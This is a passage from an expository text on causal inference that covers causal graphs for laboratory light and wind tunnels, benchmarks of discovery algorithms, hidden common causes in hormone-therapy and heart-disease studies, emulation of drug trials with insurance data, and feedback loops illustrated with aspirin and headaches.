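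All 57 arrows in the light tunnel passed easily, each with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the setting had no effect. In a trial with 25 readings under each of two settings, the p-value is smallest when every reading in one group is higher than every reading in the other. Only two of the about 1.26 × 10¹⁴ ways to divide 50 readings into two groups of 25 separate them completely, so the smallest possible p-value is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The results show this value for the effect of green light on each of the six light readings. If we allow for coin tosses that split the readings less evenly, 51 of the 57 p-values match complete separation of 50 readings.

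The wind tunnel's results are less uniform. For the arrow from the exhaust fan's power to the air pressure at the intake, the p-value was 0.082, which is no evidence of an effect by the usual standard of 0.05. Gamella and colleagues explain that they collected these data on a windy day in April 2024, when the outside pressure fluctuated by about 100 pascals and the fan changed the intake pressure by only a few. They also report a p-value of 0.029 from a more powerful test. That is still weak evidence when there are 42 arrows to test, because about two would fall below 0.05 by chance even if none of the effects existed. Physics gives a better reason to believe in the arrow, since an exhaust fan draws air in through the intake. Repeating the trial on a calm day would have given better evidence than either.

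The caption to these results gives 8 × 10⁻⁷ as the upper limit on the p-values for all the other wind-tunnel arrows, but one more is above it in the table. The effect of the downwind barometer's oversampling rate on its reading has a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is still strong evidence.

### Two definitions that approach the same graph

A missing arrow rules out a direct effect in a true causal graph, but not in a ground-truth graph for the chambers. Gamella and colleagues expect that there are effects they don't know about or that are too weak for their trials to detect. Only the arrows present in a ground-truth graph have to be correct, so deleting one always leaves another ground-truth graph, and even a graph with no arrows would meet their definition. True causal graphs work the other way round, since we can add idle arrows to one and it stays true as long as we don't create a loop.

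If a set of variables has a true causal graph, and we ignore complications about timing, the arrows of its minimal true graph are exactly those that satisfy the chambers' condition. Every true graph contains all of these arrows, and every ground-truth graph contains no others.

The chambers' definition also covers only whether a setting changes a reading, whereas a true graph must correctly predict the resulting distribution. This extra requirement is easy to meet in the standard configuration. If the computer picks the settings at random, the ordinary data already come from a randomised experiment, so the readings have the same distribution whether a setting is observed at a value or deliberately set to it.

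The wind tunnel fails the stricter definition for another reason. The outside air pressure affects all four barometers and isn't itself among the 32 variables, so it is a hidden common cause. Even when every setting is fixed, the barometers rise and fall together with the weather. A graph without arrows between them therefore violates the Markov property. But a graph in which such an arrow accounts for the dependence predicts that overwriting one barometer's reading will change another's, which is false. So no graph over these 32 variables is a true causal graph. (One of the barometers is outside the tunnel, but its reading is noisy, so holding it fixed would weaken the link between the others without removing it.)

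### A controller that creates a loop

The computer can also choose the fans' power itself, in order to keep the pressure inside the wind tunnel constant. In this pressure-control configuration, it compares the downwind barometer's reading with a target at every time step and calculates

u = 0.5 × gap + 0.1 × sum of all gaps so far + 0.001 × change in the gap since the last step

where the gap is the target minus the reading, in pascals. If u is positive, the intake fan runs at power u (up to a maximum of 1) and the exhaust fan is off. If u is negative, the exhaust fan runs instead. Suppose that the pressure has been on target and suddenly drops by 1 pascal. Then u is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.001, and the intake fan runs at about 60% power. If this reduces the gap to 0.4 pascals, u falls to 0.2 + 0.14 − 0.0006, or about 34%. Once the gap has closed, the sum of past gaps keeps the fan running.

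The graph now has two extra arrows, from the barometer's reading to each fan's power. Randomised trials supported both arrows, with p-values of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Overwriting the reading now affects the fans, because the controller responds to the overwritten number. If somebody writes in a value below the target, the intake fan speeds up even though the air pressure hasn't changed.

The fans also affect the pressure, so the graph has a loop from reading to fan and back. This loop means it is not a true causal graph, but the chambers' definition allows loops because it always specifies which change came first. The reading at one moment influences the fan's power at the next, and the fan then changes the pressure.

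The controller also hides effects, like the keeper at the sluice gate. An observer would see the fans change speed while the pressure hardly moved, and might conclude that the fans don't affect the pressure.

### How many experiments it takes to find the graph

A true causal graph must predict the result of randomising any set of variables. The light tunnel's 38 variables form 2³⁸ sets, or about 275 billion. At the device's top speed of ten readings a second, one reading per set would take about 870 years.

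A researcher who assumes that one of the possible graphs is true, and only wants to find out which, needs far fewer experiments. In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) prove that N − 1 experiments are enough for N variables if each experiment randomises one variable, and about log₂(N) + 1 are enough if each can randomise any number of variables. For 38 variables, that is 37 experiments in the first case and six in the second. Neither number can be reduced in the worst case.

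The proof considers the variables in pairs. Randomising only one variable of a pair shows whether an arrow runs from it to the other. Randomising neither shows whether there is an arrow between them, but often not its direction. Randomising both shows nothing about the arrow between them. Researchers can therefore find out whether there is an arrow, and its direction, by randomising each variable without the other, or by randomising one of them in one experiment and neither in another.

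Six experiments can do this for all 703 pairs. One way is to number the variables from 1 to 38 in six-digit binary and have each experiment randomise the variables that have a 1 in the corresponding position. Variable 5 is 000101 and variable 12 is 001100, so the third experiment randomises 12 without 5, and the sixth randomises 5 without 12. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one variable of each pair without the other. If no experiment randomises the second without the first, at least one randomises neither, because no variable has the number 111111.

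Eberhardt and colleagues assume no feedback loops, no hidden common causes and no selection bias (which arises when the variables affect which cases enter the data). They also assume that the researchers know exactly which independences hold in each experiment, and that the graph implies all of them. In the wind tunnel, a hidden common cause can lead to a wrong arrow. Suppose one experiment randomises the upwind barometer's reading, another randomises neither barometer, and none randomises only the downwind one. Randomising the upwind reading doesn't affect the downwind reading, yet the two rise and fall together when both are left alone. Under the assumptions, the only explanation is an arrow from downwind to upwind, but the readings actually move together because both respond to the weather.

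Knowing how a machine works can save even more experiments. A single experiment that randomised all 29 settings of the light tunnel at once would show which settings affect which readings, covering 261 pairs. It would also show whether any of the 36 pairs of readings are still linked when the settings are held fixed. The remaining 406 pairs, which are pairs of settings, need no experiment because the user chooses every setting and none depends on another.

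Researchers often have to work with the experiments available to them. In *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) work out which graphs a given collection of experiments cannot tell apart. They require that each variable be left alone in at least one experiment. If every experiment randomises X₁, for example, researchers cannot tell whether there is an arrow from X₂ to X₁, because randomising X₁ removes any such arrow.

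When this requirement is met, two graphs are indistinguishable if and only if they satisfy two conditions. First, they have the same links (arrows without their directions) and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not linked to each other. Second, for each experiment, they still have the same links after we delete the arrows into the randomised variables.

We can apply this rule to a version of the light tunnel that *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) uses. There a program makes the lamp's green setting depend on the red one, and the blue setting on the green one. Without interventions, the chain red → green → blue is indistinguishable from two other graphs. This is what remains of each when an experiment randomises blue or green:

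| Graph | Links left after randomising blue | Links left after randomising green |
|---|---|---|
| red → green → blue | red–green | green–blue |
| red ← green → blue | red–green | red–green, green–blue |
| red ← green ← blue | red–green, green–blue | red–green |

Randomising green, together with ordinary data, distinguishes all three graphs. Randomising blue rules out only the last one, so an experimenter who chose blue would still not know whether red influences green or green influences red.

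### How discovery algorithms do on the chambers

The first algorithms that Gamella and colleagues tried on the light tunnel found the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp but had trouble with the curved effect of the polarisers and with the small LEDs, which the lamp usually outshines. On time-series data from the wind tunnel, another algorithm did about as well as random guessing.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods on both devices, including recent AI models trained on large numbers of simulated causal systems. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its proposed arrows that are correct with the share of the graph's arrows that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Using only data without interventions, an AI model called TabCausal scored 0.50 on the light tunnel, the best of any method. About 78% of the arrows it proposed were correct,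 but it found only 37% of the graph's 57 arrows. The best score on the wind tunnel was 0.37.

Performance on simulated data did not predict these results. The AI model FoundCause scored highest on the simulated systems (0.62) but only 0.08 on the light tunnel, below the 0.14 scored by a crude method that puts the variables in random order. This supports the case for building the devices.

On the light tunnel, data from interventions reduced TabCausal's errors from 40 to 29, where each error is one change needed to turn its graph into the reference graph. A graph with no arrows would have 57 errors. Interventional data also raised the F1 of an algorithm by Hauser and Bühlmann from 0.45 to 0.53. On the wind tunnel, it did not help that algorithm, whose F1 went from 0.21 to 0.20.

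Scores from different papers are hard to compare because many papers use only part of the graph. *FoundCause* (2026) and *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) both test on 20 of the light tunnel's variables, with 39 arrows. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) uses eight variables, and a method that allows for nonlinear effects clearly outperforms its competitors on them.

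A language model can also draw on general knowledge about lamps and sensors. *CausalSteward* (2026) describes a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5 that could ask a human expert about the light tunnel. The system found 89% of the arrows, far more than TabCausal, and wrongly proposed only 4% of the absent ones. But far more arrows are absent than present, so its graph still differed from the reference graph in 76 places.

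Many of the extra arrows concerned the device's electronics, and the system often gave coherent reasons for them. Some may be real effects that Gamella and colleagues left out, and others may be negligible or imaginary. The reference graph doesn't show which are real, because a missing arrow there doesn't rule out an effect. Randomised trials of the proposed arrows could confirm the real ones if their effects were large enough to detect.

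## Hormone therapy and heart disease: hidden common causes

The hidden common cause in the wind tunnel was the weather, which is easy to identify and measure. Medical researchers often have to guess what the hidden causes are. A widely cited example is hormone therapy, which gives women after the menopause the oestrogen that their ovaries no longer make. In the 1980s and 1990s, women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks than women who didn't, and many researchers concluded that hormones protect the heart. In 2002 a randomised trial found no such protection and some signs of harm. The usual explanation is that healthy habits and money made women both more likely to take hormones and less likely to get heart disease. This probably explains part of the disagreement between the earlier studies and the trial, but less of it than is commonly thought.

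### What the nurses' questionnaires suggested

*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that US hormone prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. It also cites a 1998 analysis that pooled the observational studies. Women who took oestrogen with progestin, a second hormone, had a relative risk of coronary heart disease of 0.66, meaning that they developed it at about two-thirds the rate of women who took neither. The 95% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 0.53 to 0.84.

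The Nurses' Health Study began in 1976, when 121,700 nurses aged 30 to 55 filled in a health questionnaire, and they received a new one every two years. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) followed 70,533 of them after the menopause, until 1996. In that time 1,258 had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. After adjustment for age alone, current hormone users had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never used hormones. But the users were leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for such differences raised the ratio to 0.61 (0.52 to 0.71), and for women on oestrogen plus progestin it was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85).

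To interpret these ratios as the effect of the hormones, we have to assume this graph:

- measured risk factors → therapy
- measured risk factors → heart disease
- therapy → heart disease

The rival graph adds unmeasured habits and income as a common cause, with one arrow to therapy and another to heart disease. It may or may not keep the arrow from therapy to heart disease.

Grodstein and colleagues considered this possibility and concluded that lifestyle "probably does not explain our observations". They pointed out that all the women were registered nurses, who know about health care and have access to it, and that users and non-users differed little in diet, exercise and screening. The results were also almost the same when they looked only at nurses who saw a doctor regularly. However, they did not adjust for income, and nurses with similar salaries can live in households with very different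 incomes.

A hidden cause would have to be strong to produce the study's ratio of 0.61 by itself. Suppose that hormones do nothing, that health-conscious women have a third of other women's risk, and that they make up 80% of users but only 35% of never-users. If other women's risk is set at 1, the average risk is 0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 = 0.47 for users and 0.35 × ⅓ + 0.65 = 0.77 for never-users, which gives a ratio of 0.61. This effect would have to be in addition to those of weight, smoking and the other measured factors, and adjusting for all of those moved the estimate only from 0.54 to 0.61.

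### What the trial found

*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 at 40 American clinics. The hormone group of 8,506 women took a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin, and the other 8,102 took a placebo. Random assignment made the groups very similar. In both, the average body mass index was 28.5 and 10.5% of the women smoked. Random assignment should also have roughly balanced habits and incomes that nobody recorded.

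The trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it after an average of 5.2 years, three years early, because there were too many breast cancers and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur in two groups over time and can be read much like a relative risk. The hormones added seven cases of coronary heart disease per 10,000 women per year.

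That interval is not adjusted for the repeated checks on the data or the many outcomes studied. The final count for the treatment period gave 1.18 (0.95 to 1.45). So the harm to the heart is uncertain, but the one-third reduction seen in the observational studies is well outside both intervals.

### Why no graph is true without the common cause

Suppose the sceptics are right that habits (Z) influence both therapy (X) and heart disease (Y), and that therapy has no effect on the heart. The graph over all three variables is X ← Z → Y. Peters and colleagues state that if we leave Z out, no graph over X and Y is true. Their paper doesn't spell out the proof, which is short.

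If researchers randomise X, the joint distribution of X and Y becomes

p̃(x) × the sum, over the values z, of p(z) × p(y | z) = p̃(x) × p(y)

Heart disease therefore stays as common as before, whatever the treatment. In the same way, randomising Y gives p(x) × p̃(y). Only three DAGs over X and Y exist, and we can test each against these results:

- **X → Y** predicts p̃(x) × p(y | x) when somebody randomises X. This is correct only if p(y | x) = p(y).
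- **Y → X** predicts p̃(y) × p(x | y) when somebody randomises Y. This is correct only if p(x | y) = p(x).
- **No arrow** has the Markov property only if p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y).

Each of the three conditions is equivalent to X and Y being independent, so every graph fails if habits make therapy and heart disease dependent. With the invented numbers above, X → Y predicts that a trial would find 39% less heart disease among the women on hormones. Y → X predicts that giving women heart disease would make them less likely to take hormones. The graph with no arrow makes the right predictions for both experiments, but it wrongly implies that users and non-users have equal rates of heart disease in the observational data.

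The result needs slightly more care than the original wording suggests. Peters and colleagues assume that X ← Z → Y is the *only* true graph over the three variables, but we can always add an idle arrow from X to Y, so they must mean the minimal one. The proof also requires X and Y to be dependent, and a common cause doesn't guarantee this. Let Z record two independent coin flips, and let X respond only to the first and Y only to the second. X and Y are then independent, and the graph with no arrow between them is true even though causal sufficiency fails. (This can't happen if Z has only two values and influences both.)

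In the clinic example, the drug does have an effect and severity is the common cause. Without the record of severity, the possible graphs compare with the trial as follows:

| | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it | Fits the clinic's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug → recovery | 58% | 62% | yes |
| recovery → drug | 60% | 60% | yes |
| no arrow | 60% | 60% | no |
| Result of the trial | 70% | 50% | |

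The arrow from drug to recovery points in the right direction, but the graph still gives the wrong sign for the effect. Data from more patients wouldn't fix this, because the clinic's proportions are already exact.

### Starting the clock when treatment starts

The hormone trial and the nurses' study also made different comparisons. The trial compared women who *started* hormones with women who didn't, from the day they started, while the nurses' study compared women who were *currently taking* hormones with women who had never taken them. *Point: Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* (2015) explains that this matters because the risk of a heart attack in the trials was highest in the first years of use and fell later. Most current users in the observational studies were already past the period of highest risk when researchers began to follow them.

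The nurses filled in questionnaires only every two years, which made early harm even harder to see. Grodstein and colleagues classified each nurse by what she had reported at the start of each two-year period. If she began taking hormones a month after returning the form and had a heart attack a year later, they counted her as a woman who wasn't taking hormones. They acknowledged that this limited what they could learn about the first months of use.

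Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, went back to the nurses' data and treated them as a sequence of trials. In each one, they divided the eligible women into those who started oestrogen plus progestin and those who did not. The main analysis kept every woman in her original group even if she later changed her mind, as the analysis of the real trial did. A second analysis estimated what would have happened if all the women had stuck to their original choice. The hazard ratios for coronary heart disease were:

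| | Starters against non-starters | If all had stuck to their choice |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) | 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) | 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49) |
| Within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 0.54 (0.19 to 1.51) |
| Later than that | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) | 1.20 (0.78 to 1.84) |

Comparing starters with non-starters moves the estimate for combined therapy from 0.64 to 0.96, so the apparent protection almost disappears. The original estimate differed from the trial's 1.29 by a factor of 2. The new comparison accounts for a factor of 1.5 and leaves a gap of 1.34. So more than half of the original gap arose because the first analysis made a different comparison from the trial. This split is rough, since all these estimates have wide intervals.

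Hernán and colleagues think two further differences could explain most of the remaining discrepancy. The trial followed women for a shorter time, so the risky early years counted for more, and its participants were further past menopause. Chance could also explain it, because the two intervals overlap considerably.

Hidden causes could still account for some of the gap, but the re-analysis used the same group of nurses, with the same unrecorded habits and incomes. Health-conscious women are presumably more likely both to start taking hormones and to keep taking them. If their habits had produced most of the apparent protection, a good part of it should have remained in the re-analysis. Habits could still explain most of the apparent protection if women who keep taking hormones are much more health-conscious than women who start.

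The difference in time since menopause is also a problem for using the trial to test a graph, because the definition requires the observational and experimental distributions to come from the same population. The trial's participants were 63 years old on average, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* (2026) notes that most began treatment long after the menopause. If hormones affect younger and older women differently, a graph can be true of the nurses and still wrongly predict the trial's results.

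There is some evidence that they do. A parallel trial gave oestrogen alone to women without a uterus. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports no overall protection, but a hazard ratio of 0.63 among women aged 50 to 59. The evidence for protection in this age group is weak because the confidence interval, 0.36 to 1.08, includes 1.

The re-analysis was controversial even among its co-authors. Hernán recalls that they negotiated its wording for years, that one withdrew his name after the journal had accepted it, and that others published critical commentaries on their own article. He believes that starting follow-up too late played a key role in what he calls the hormone "debacle".

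### Imitating 32 trials with insurance records

We need more than one case to learn how often hidden common causes spoil observational studies. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) presents a more systematic test called RCT-DUPLICATE, which imitated 32 drug trials using three American databases of insurance claims. The researchers chose trials that looked possible to imitate, and registered their plan for each one before analysing the outcomes.

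For each trial, the researchers found patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the two treatments. They used more than 100 recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of getting one drug rather than the other, then matched patients whose probabilities were nearly equal. Matching accounts for common causes in the records, but it can fail if others are missing.

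They used three yes-or-no measures of agreement:

- **Significance agreement:** both studies lead to the same conclusion about whether the treatments differ. The project also counted partial agreement, where a trial meant to show that a drug was no worse than another and the database suggested that it was better.
- **Estimate agreement:** the database estimate lies inside the trial's 95% interval.
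- **Standardised difference agreement:** the gap between the estimates is no larger than chance would usually produce. The researchers divide the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios by its standard error and require a result between −1.96 and 1.96.

On the last measure, the original nurses' estimate for combined therapy scores about 3.8 in absolute value, so it disagrees with the hormone trial. The re-analysis scores 1.85, so it narrowly agrees with the trial.

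Estimate agreement and standardised difference agreement are easy to reach when the trial is small. One of the 32 trials had an interval from 0.59 to 2.79, and almost any plausible database result would have agreed with it. It therefore helps to look at the correlation between trial and database results as well:

| | All 32 trials | 16 close imitations | 16 less close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
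| Significance agreement | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference agreement | 75% | 88% | 69% |

An imitation counted as close if the database could represent the comparison treatment and the outcome reasonably well, and if the trial had none of four features that insurance records can't reproduce. One such feature is starting treatment in hospital, because insurance claims don't record drugs given there. Wang and Schneeweiss worked out this classification afterwards, so comparing close and less close imitations was not a planned test.

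The results most relevant to hidden causes concern three diabetes drugs that the original trials had compared with a placebo. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary practice, so the researchers used patients starting a much cheaper, older class of drug as the comparison group. They expected this to bias the results, because insurance claims contain little about income and social position. The trials found hazard ratios for heart problems of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00, whereas the databases gave 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81. All three drugs looked better in the databases than in the trials, as we would expect if better-off patients were more likely to get the expensive drug and had healthier hearts anyway. Only the third difference is clearly larger than chance would explain.

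Recorded common causes biased the estimates far more before matching. In LEADER, a trial of another diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87. A crude comparison in the databases gave 0.57, and matching brought it to 0.82.

The largest disagreement was over IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease. The new treatment reduced flare-ups in the trial (0.85) but appeared to increase them in the database (1.13). Hidden causes probably had little to do with this difference. The trial required patients to stop their usual maintenance treatment when they joined, which can itself bring on flare-ups. Patients in ordinary care rarely do that, so the database analysis estimated a different effect from the trial, as the original nurses' study had.

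The project also looked directly for signs of hidden causes by checking outcomes for which the right answer was already known. One database study compared two blood-thinning drugs that shouldn't affect the risk of pneumonia, but patients on one had 17% fewer hospital stays for it (5% to 27%), which suggests they were healthier to begin with. Of 35 such checks, 83% came out as expected.

Later work also found better agreement when trials were closely imitated, though agreement was weaker overall. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and imitations from 49 studies, including most of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. The correlation between their results was 0.58, and 79% of the pairs agreed by the standardised difference. Among the 62 close imitations, the correlation was 0.83 and 87% agreed.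 These figures include a correction from July 2026, which changed them only slightly. On average, the imitations were not biased in either direction.

Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that disagreements come mainly from mismatched designs rather than from any inherent weakness of observational data. Their own statistics give this only limited support, because the design features in their final model explain about 10% of the variation in agreement. Chance and hidden causes could explain much of the rest. Researchers also usually knew the trial's result before they imitated it, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so unsuccessful imitations may have gone unpublished. RCT-DUPLICATE did predict the results of two trials before they came out, and both predictions met all three criteria.

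Trials of cancer treatments seem harder to imitate. *Target trial emulation in oncology* (2026) finds that only 9 of 21 imitations matched their trials in both statistical significance and estimated effect. These nine typically reproduced 80% of their trial's entry criteria, compared with 52% for the rest.

### Graphs that leave room for hidden causes

Researchers can represent a common cause that is missing from the data with a latent projection, a more general kind of graph that keeps only the measured variables. It has an ordinary arrow from X to Y if X influences Y directly or through unmeasured variables, and a double-headed arrow, X ↔ Y, if X and Y have a hidden common cause. A graph with a double-headed arrow can't be a true causal graph, but researchers can still use it to make predictions.

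If habits are the only link between therapy (X) and heart disease (Y), the latent projection is X ↔ Y. This graph correctly allows X and Y to be correlated and correctly predicts that randomising either leaves the other unchanged, while no DAG over X and Y alone can do both.

Without the clinic's record of severity, the latent projection has both an ordinary arrow and a double-headed one between drug and recovery. This graph limits the drug's effect but doesn't determine it. Of the 1,000 patients, 290 took the drug and recovered, and they would also recover if a trial assigned them to it. Nobody knows how the 500 untreated patients would have done on the drug, so recovery with the drug lies somewhere between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, recovery without it lies between 31% and 81%. The trial's 70% and 50% fall within these limits, but so could the recovery rates for a drug that had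 no effect or was harmful.

Measuring another variable sometimes gives an exact answer. Pearl's 1995 paper on causal diagrams describes the case where a treatment X works only through a measured intermediate step M, and the hidden cause of X and Y has no influence on M except through X. The effect of X on M is then visible in the data, and so is the effect of M on Y once we hold X fixed. Combining them gives

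p(y | do(x)) = the sum, over m, of p(m | x) × the sum, over x′, of p(y | x′, m) × p(x′)

For hormones, M might be blood cholesterol level. But diet affects cholesterol too, and hormones may act on the heart in other ways, so the formula would probably give a wrong answer.

Peters and colleagues also mention maximal ancestral graphs, which have at most one link between any two variables. An arrow from X to Y means that X causes Y, directly or indirectly, but the two may also share a hidden common cause. The FCI algorithm uses independences in the data to reconstruct part of such a graph. With data on only hormone therapy and heart disease, it could not determine the direction of the arrow, but adding two more variables might be enough.

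Suppose a doctor's enthusiasm for hormones and the local price of hormones are unrelated, and both are linked to whether a woman takes them. Suppose also that both are linked to heart disease, but not among women with the same therapy status. If hidden habits influenced both therapy and heart disease, therapy would be a collider between the doctor's enthusiasm and those habits, so the doctor's enthusiasm would be linked to heart disease among women with the same therapy status. Since there is no such link, therapy must affect heart disease without a hidden common cause, and the observational comparison gives the same answer as a trial. This argument assumes faithfulness and needs enough data to tell a weak link from none.

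## Aspirin and headache: feedback and the choice of time points

If habits and income are the hidden common causes of hormone therapy and heart disease, researchers could in principle find a true causal graph by measuring them. But measuring more variables doesn't help when two variables influence each other. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues, 2025) discusses the example of aspirin, which relieves headaches, while headaches make people take aspirin.

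### Two experiments that no DAG can predict

In a DAG, an intervention can change only the descendants of its target. If randomising aspirin changes headaches, a path of arrows must therefore lead from aspirin to headache. If randomising headaches changes how much aspirin people take, another path must lead back. The two paths form a loop, so no DAG can contain both, whatever other variables it includes.

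Here is an example with invented numbers. Let A be the number of aspirin tablets someone takes in a week and H the hours of headache, both measured from their usual values:

A = 0.5 × H + N₁

H = −0.8 × A + N₂

People take half a tablet more for every extra hour of headache, and each tablet removes 0.8 hours. The noise terms N₁ and N₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting each equation into the other gives the joint solution:

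A = (N₁ + 0.5 × N₂) / 1.4

H = (N₂ − 0.8 × N₁) / 1.4

Both variables have mean 0, and their correlation is −0.21. Setting A to 1 replaces the first equation and leaves H = −0.8 + N₂, so the mean of H is −0.8. Setting H to 1 leaves A = 0.5 + N₁, with a mean of 0.5. The three possible DAGs make these predictions:

| | Mean of H under do(A = 1) | Mean of A under do(H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A → H | −0.24 | 0 |
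| H → A | 0 | −0.18 |
| no arrow | 0 | 0 |
| What the experiments would find | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The graph A → H gives an estimate of less than a third of aspirin's true benefit, because people who take more tablets often do so because of their headaches. The graph H → A predicts that giving people headaches would make them take *less* aspirin. The graph with no arrow also violates the Markov property, since A and H are correlated. If N₂ had variance 1.6, however, the two influences would cancel in the data, making A and H independent although each affects the other. The graph with no arrow would then fit the data perfectly but fail both experiments.

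### Putting dates on the variables

The loop disappears if each variable refers to a single moment. For example, the variables could be a person's headache at noon, whether they take aspirin at one o'clock, and their headache at two. The noon headache influences whether they take aspirin, and the aspirin influences the later headache. Headaches also tend to last, so a third arrow runs from the noon headache to the one at two o'clock. No arrow can point backwards in time, because causes come before their effects.

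Splitting the headache into one at noon and one at two o'clock also shows that the noon headache is a common cause of aspirin use and the later headache. Suppose that each extra point of pain at noon leads people to take half a tablet more and, with aspirin use held fixed, adds 0.9 points of pain at two o'clock, while each tablet removes 0.8 points. If the noon headache and the noise in aspirin use both have variance 1, people who take one tablet more than average have only 0.44 points less pain than average at two o'clock, because they started with 0.4 points more on average. Comparing people with the same noon headache gives the correct reduction of 0.8 points per tablet.

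If nobody recorded the noon headache, it would be a hidden common cause. That headache may have depended on a tablet taken at eleven, which depended on a headache at ten. Reisach and colleagues warn that earlier values can act as unmeasured common causes in any data set, and that accounting for all of them may lead to an infinite regress.

Assigning each variable a time point also requires measuring often enough. This is easy with headaches, but Reisach and colleagues doubt that variables that interact at high frequency, such as stock prices or gene activity, can always be separated into a meaningful DAG.

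### What an undated graph leaves open

Many textbooks draw the graph A → H without dates. The arrow means that taking aspirin may change a later headache, but the missing arrow from H to A is ambiguous. It could mean that a headache can't affect whether somebody took aspirin before it, which is true but provides no information about aspirin, because no event can affect an earlier one. Or it could mean that headaches don't affect whether people take aspirin afterwards, which is false.

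The arrow from aspirin to headache could be taken to mean that aspirin comes first, but Reisach and colleagues argue that the graph doesn't show which of two variables came first when no path of arrows connects them.

They propose stating the time points of every variable. Their theory begins with a DAG in which each variable refers to one moment and every arrow runs forwards in time. A *composite* variable combines the values from several moments, for example by adding or averaging them. It may also be the value at a randomly chosen moment, as when a clinic sees its patients at irregular times. One composite variable causes another if some component of the first causes some component of the second and the two components can occur in the same case.

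Two variables can form a loop only if at least one of them covers several moments. There are therefore two ways to justify assuming that there is no loop, which Reisach and colleagues illustrate with a treatment at hours 0 and 6 and a symptom at hours 4 and 10.

*Time-acyclicity* means that the last moment of one variable always comes before the first moment of the other. If the graph contains only the treatment at hour 0 and the symptom at hour 10, the symptom can't cause the treatment. Researchers can tell this from the measurement schedule, without knowing anything about the disease.

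*Effect-acyclicity* means that the time order would allow a loop but none exists. The average treatment and the average symptom overlap in time, so the symptom at hour 4 could influence the treatment at hour 6. If the hospital gives the second dose regardless of symptoms, the symptom has no such influence and the averages form a DAG. If doctors adjust the dose to the patient's condition and the treatment works, there is a loop. Justifying a DAG by effect-acyclicity therefore requires evidence about how the doctors behave.

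A stronger version of effect-acyclicity rules out loops whatever time points are chosen. For example, solar flares can cause power cuts, but never the reverse. Reisach and colleagues point out that when we can be this certain, one of the variables is often impossible to randomise, and they make the same criticism of the popular example of altitude and temperature.

Researchers could raise a patient's average dose by increasing the dose at hour 0 or at hour 6, and the effects might differ. Reisach and colleagues allow either intervention, so a composite variable such as the average dose may not have the single experimental distribution that the definition of a true causal graph requires.

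A graph of composite variables can also be acyclic and still wrong. In another example, aspirin at hour 0 cures a headache at hour 2, while a headache at hour 8 keeps the person off work at hour 10. If we average the two headaches, the rules for composite variables give the chain aspirin → headache → absence. Yet aspirin and absence are independent, because the aspirin has no effect on the later headache. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would conclude that absence causes the headache, although both headaches came before it.

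The chain isn't a true causal graph either, because it falsely implies that aspirin and absence are independent given the average headache. Among days with the same average, those with aspirin tend to have a milder early headache and therefore a worse late one, which makes absence more likely.

### Keeping the loop

The other remedy is to give up the requirement of a DAG. In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) develop a general theory of structural equation models with loops, in which interventions work as before. The two aspirin equations already form such a model. Its graph has arrows in both directions, and the model correctly predicts −0.8 and 0.5.

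But the meaning of the equations is less obvious, since we can't compute A before H or H before A. We can read them as rules for repeated adjustment. Suppose someone starts a stressful job that would by itself add seven hours of headache a week. They take 3.5 more tablets, which cuts the extra headaches to 4.2 hours. They then cut back to 2.1 extra tablets, and the extra headaches rise to 5.3 hours. Each swing is 40% as large as the last, and the numbers settle at 5 hours and 2.5 tablets, which is the solution of the equations for N₁ = 0 and N₂ = 7. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) emphasises that the noise has to stay constant during the adjustment. If the job's stress changed every week, the numbers might never settle.

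Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, offer another reading, in which the equations describe where a continuously changing system comes to rest. One of their examples is a row of masses on springs. If three identical springs join two masses to each other and to walls 90 centimetres apart, friction eventually stops any movement. Each mass then sits halfway between its neighbours, at 30 and 60 centimetres.

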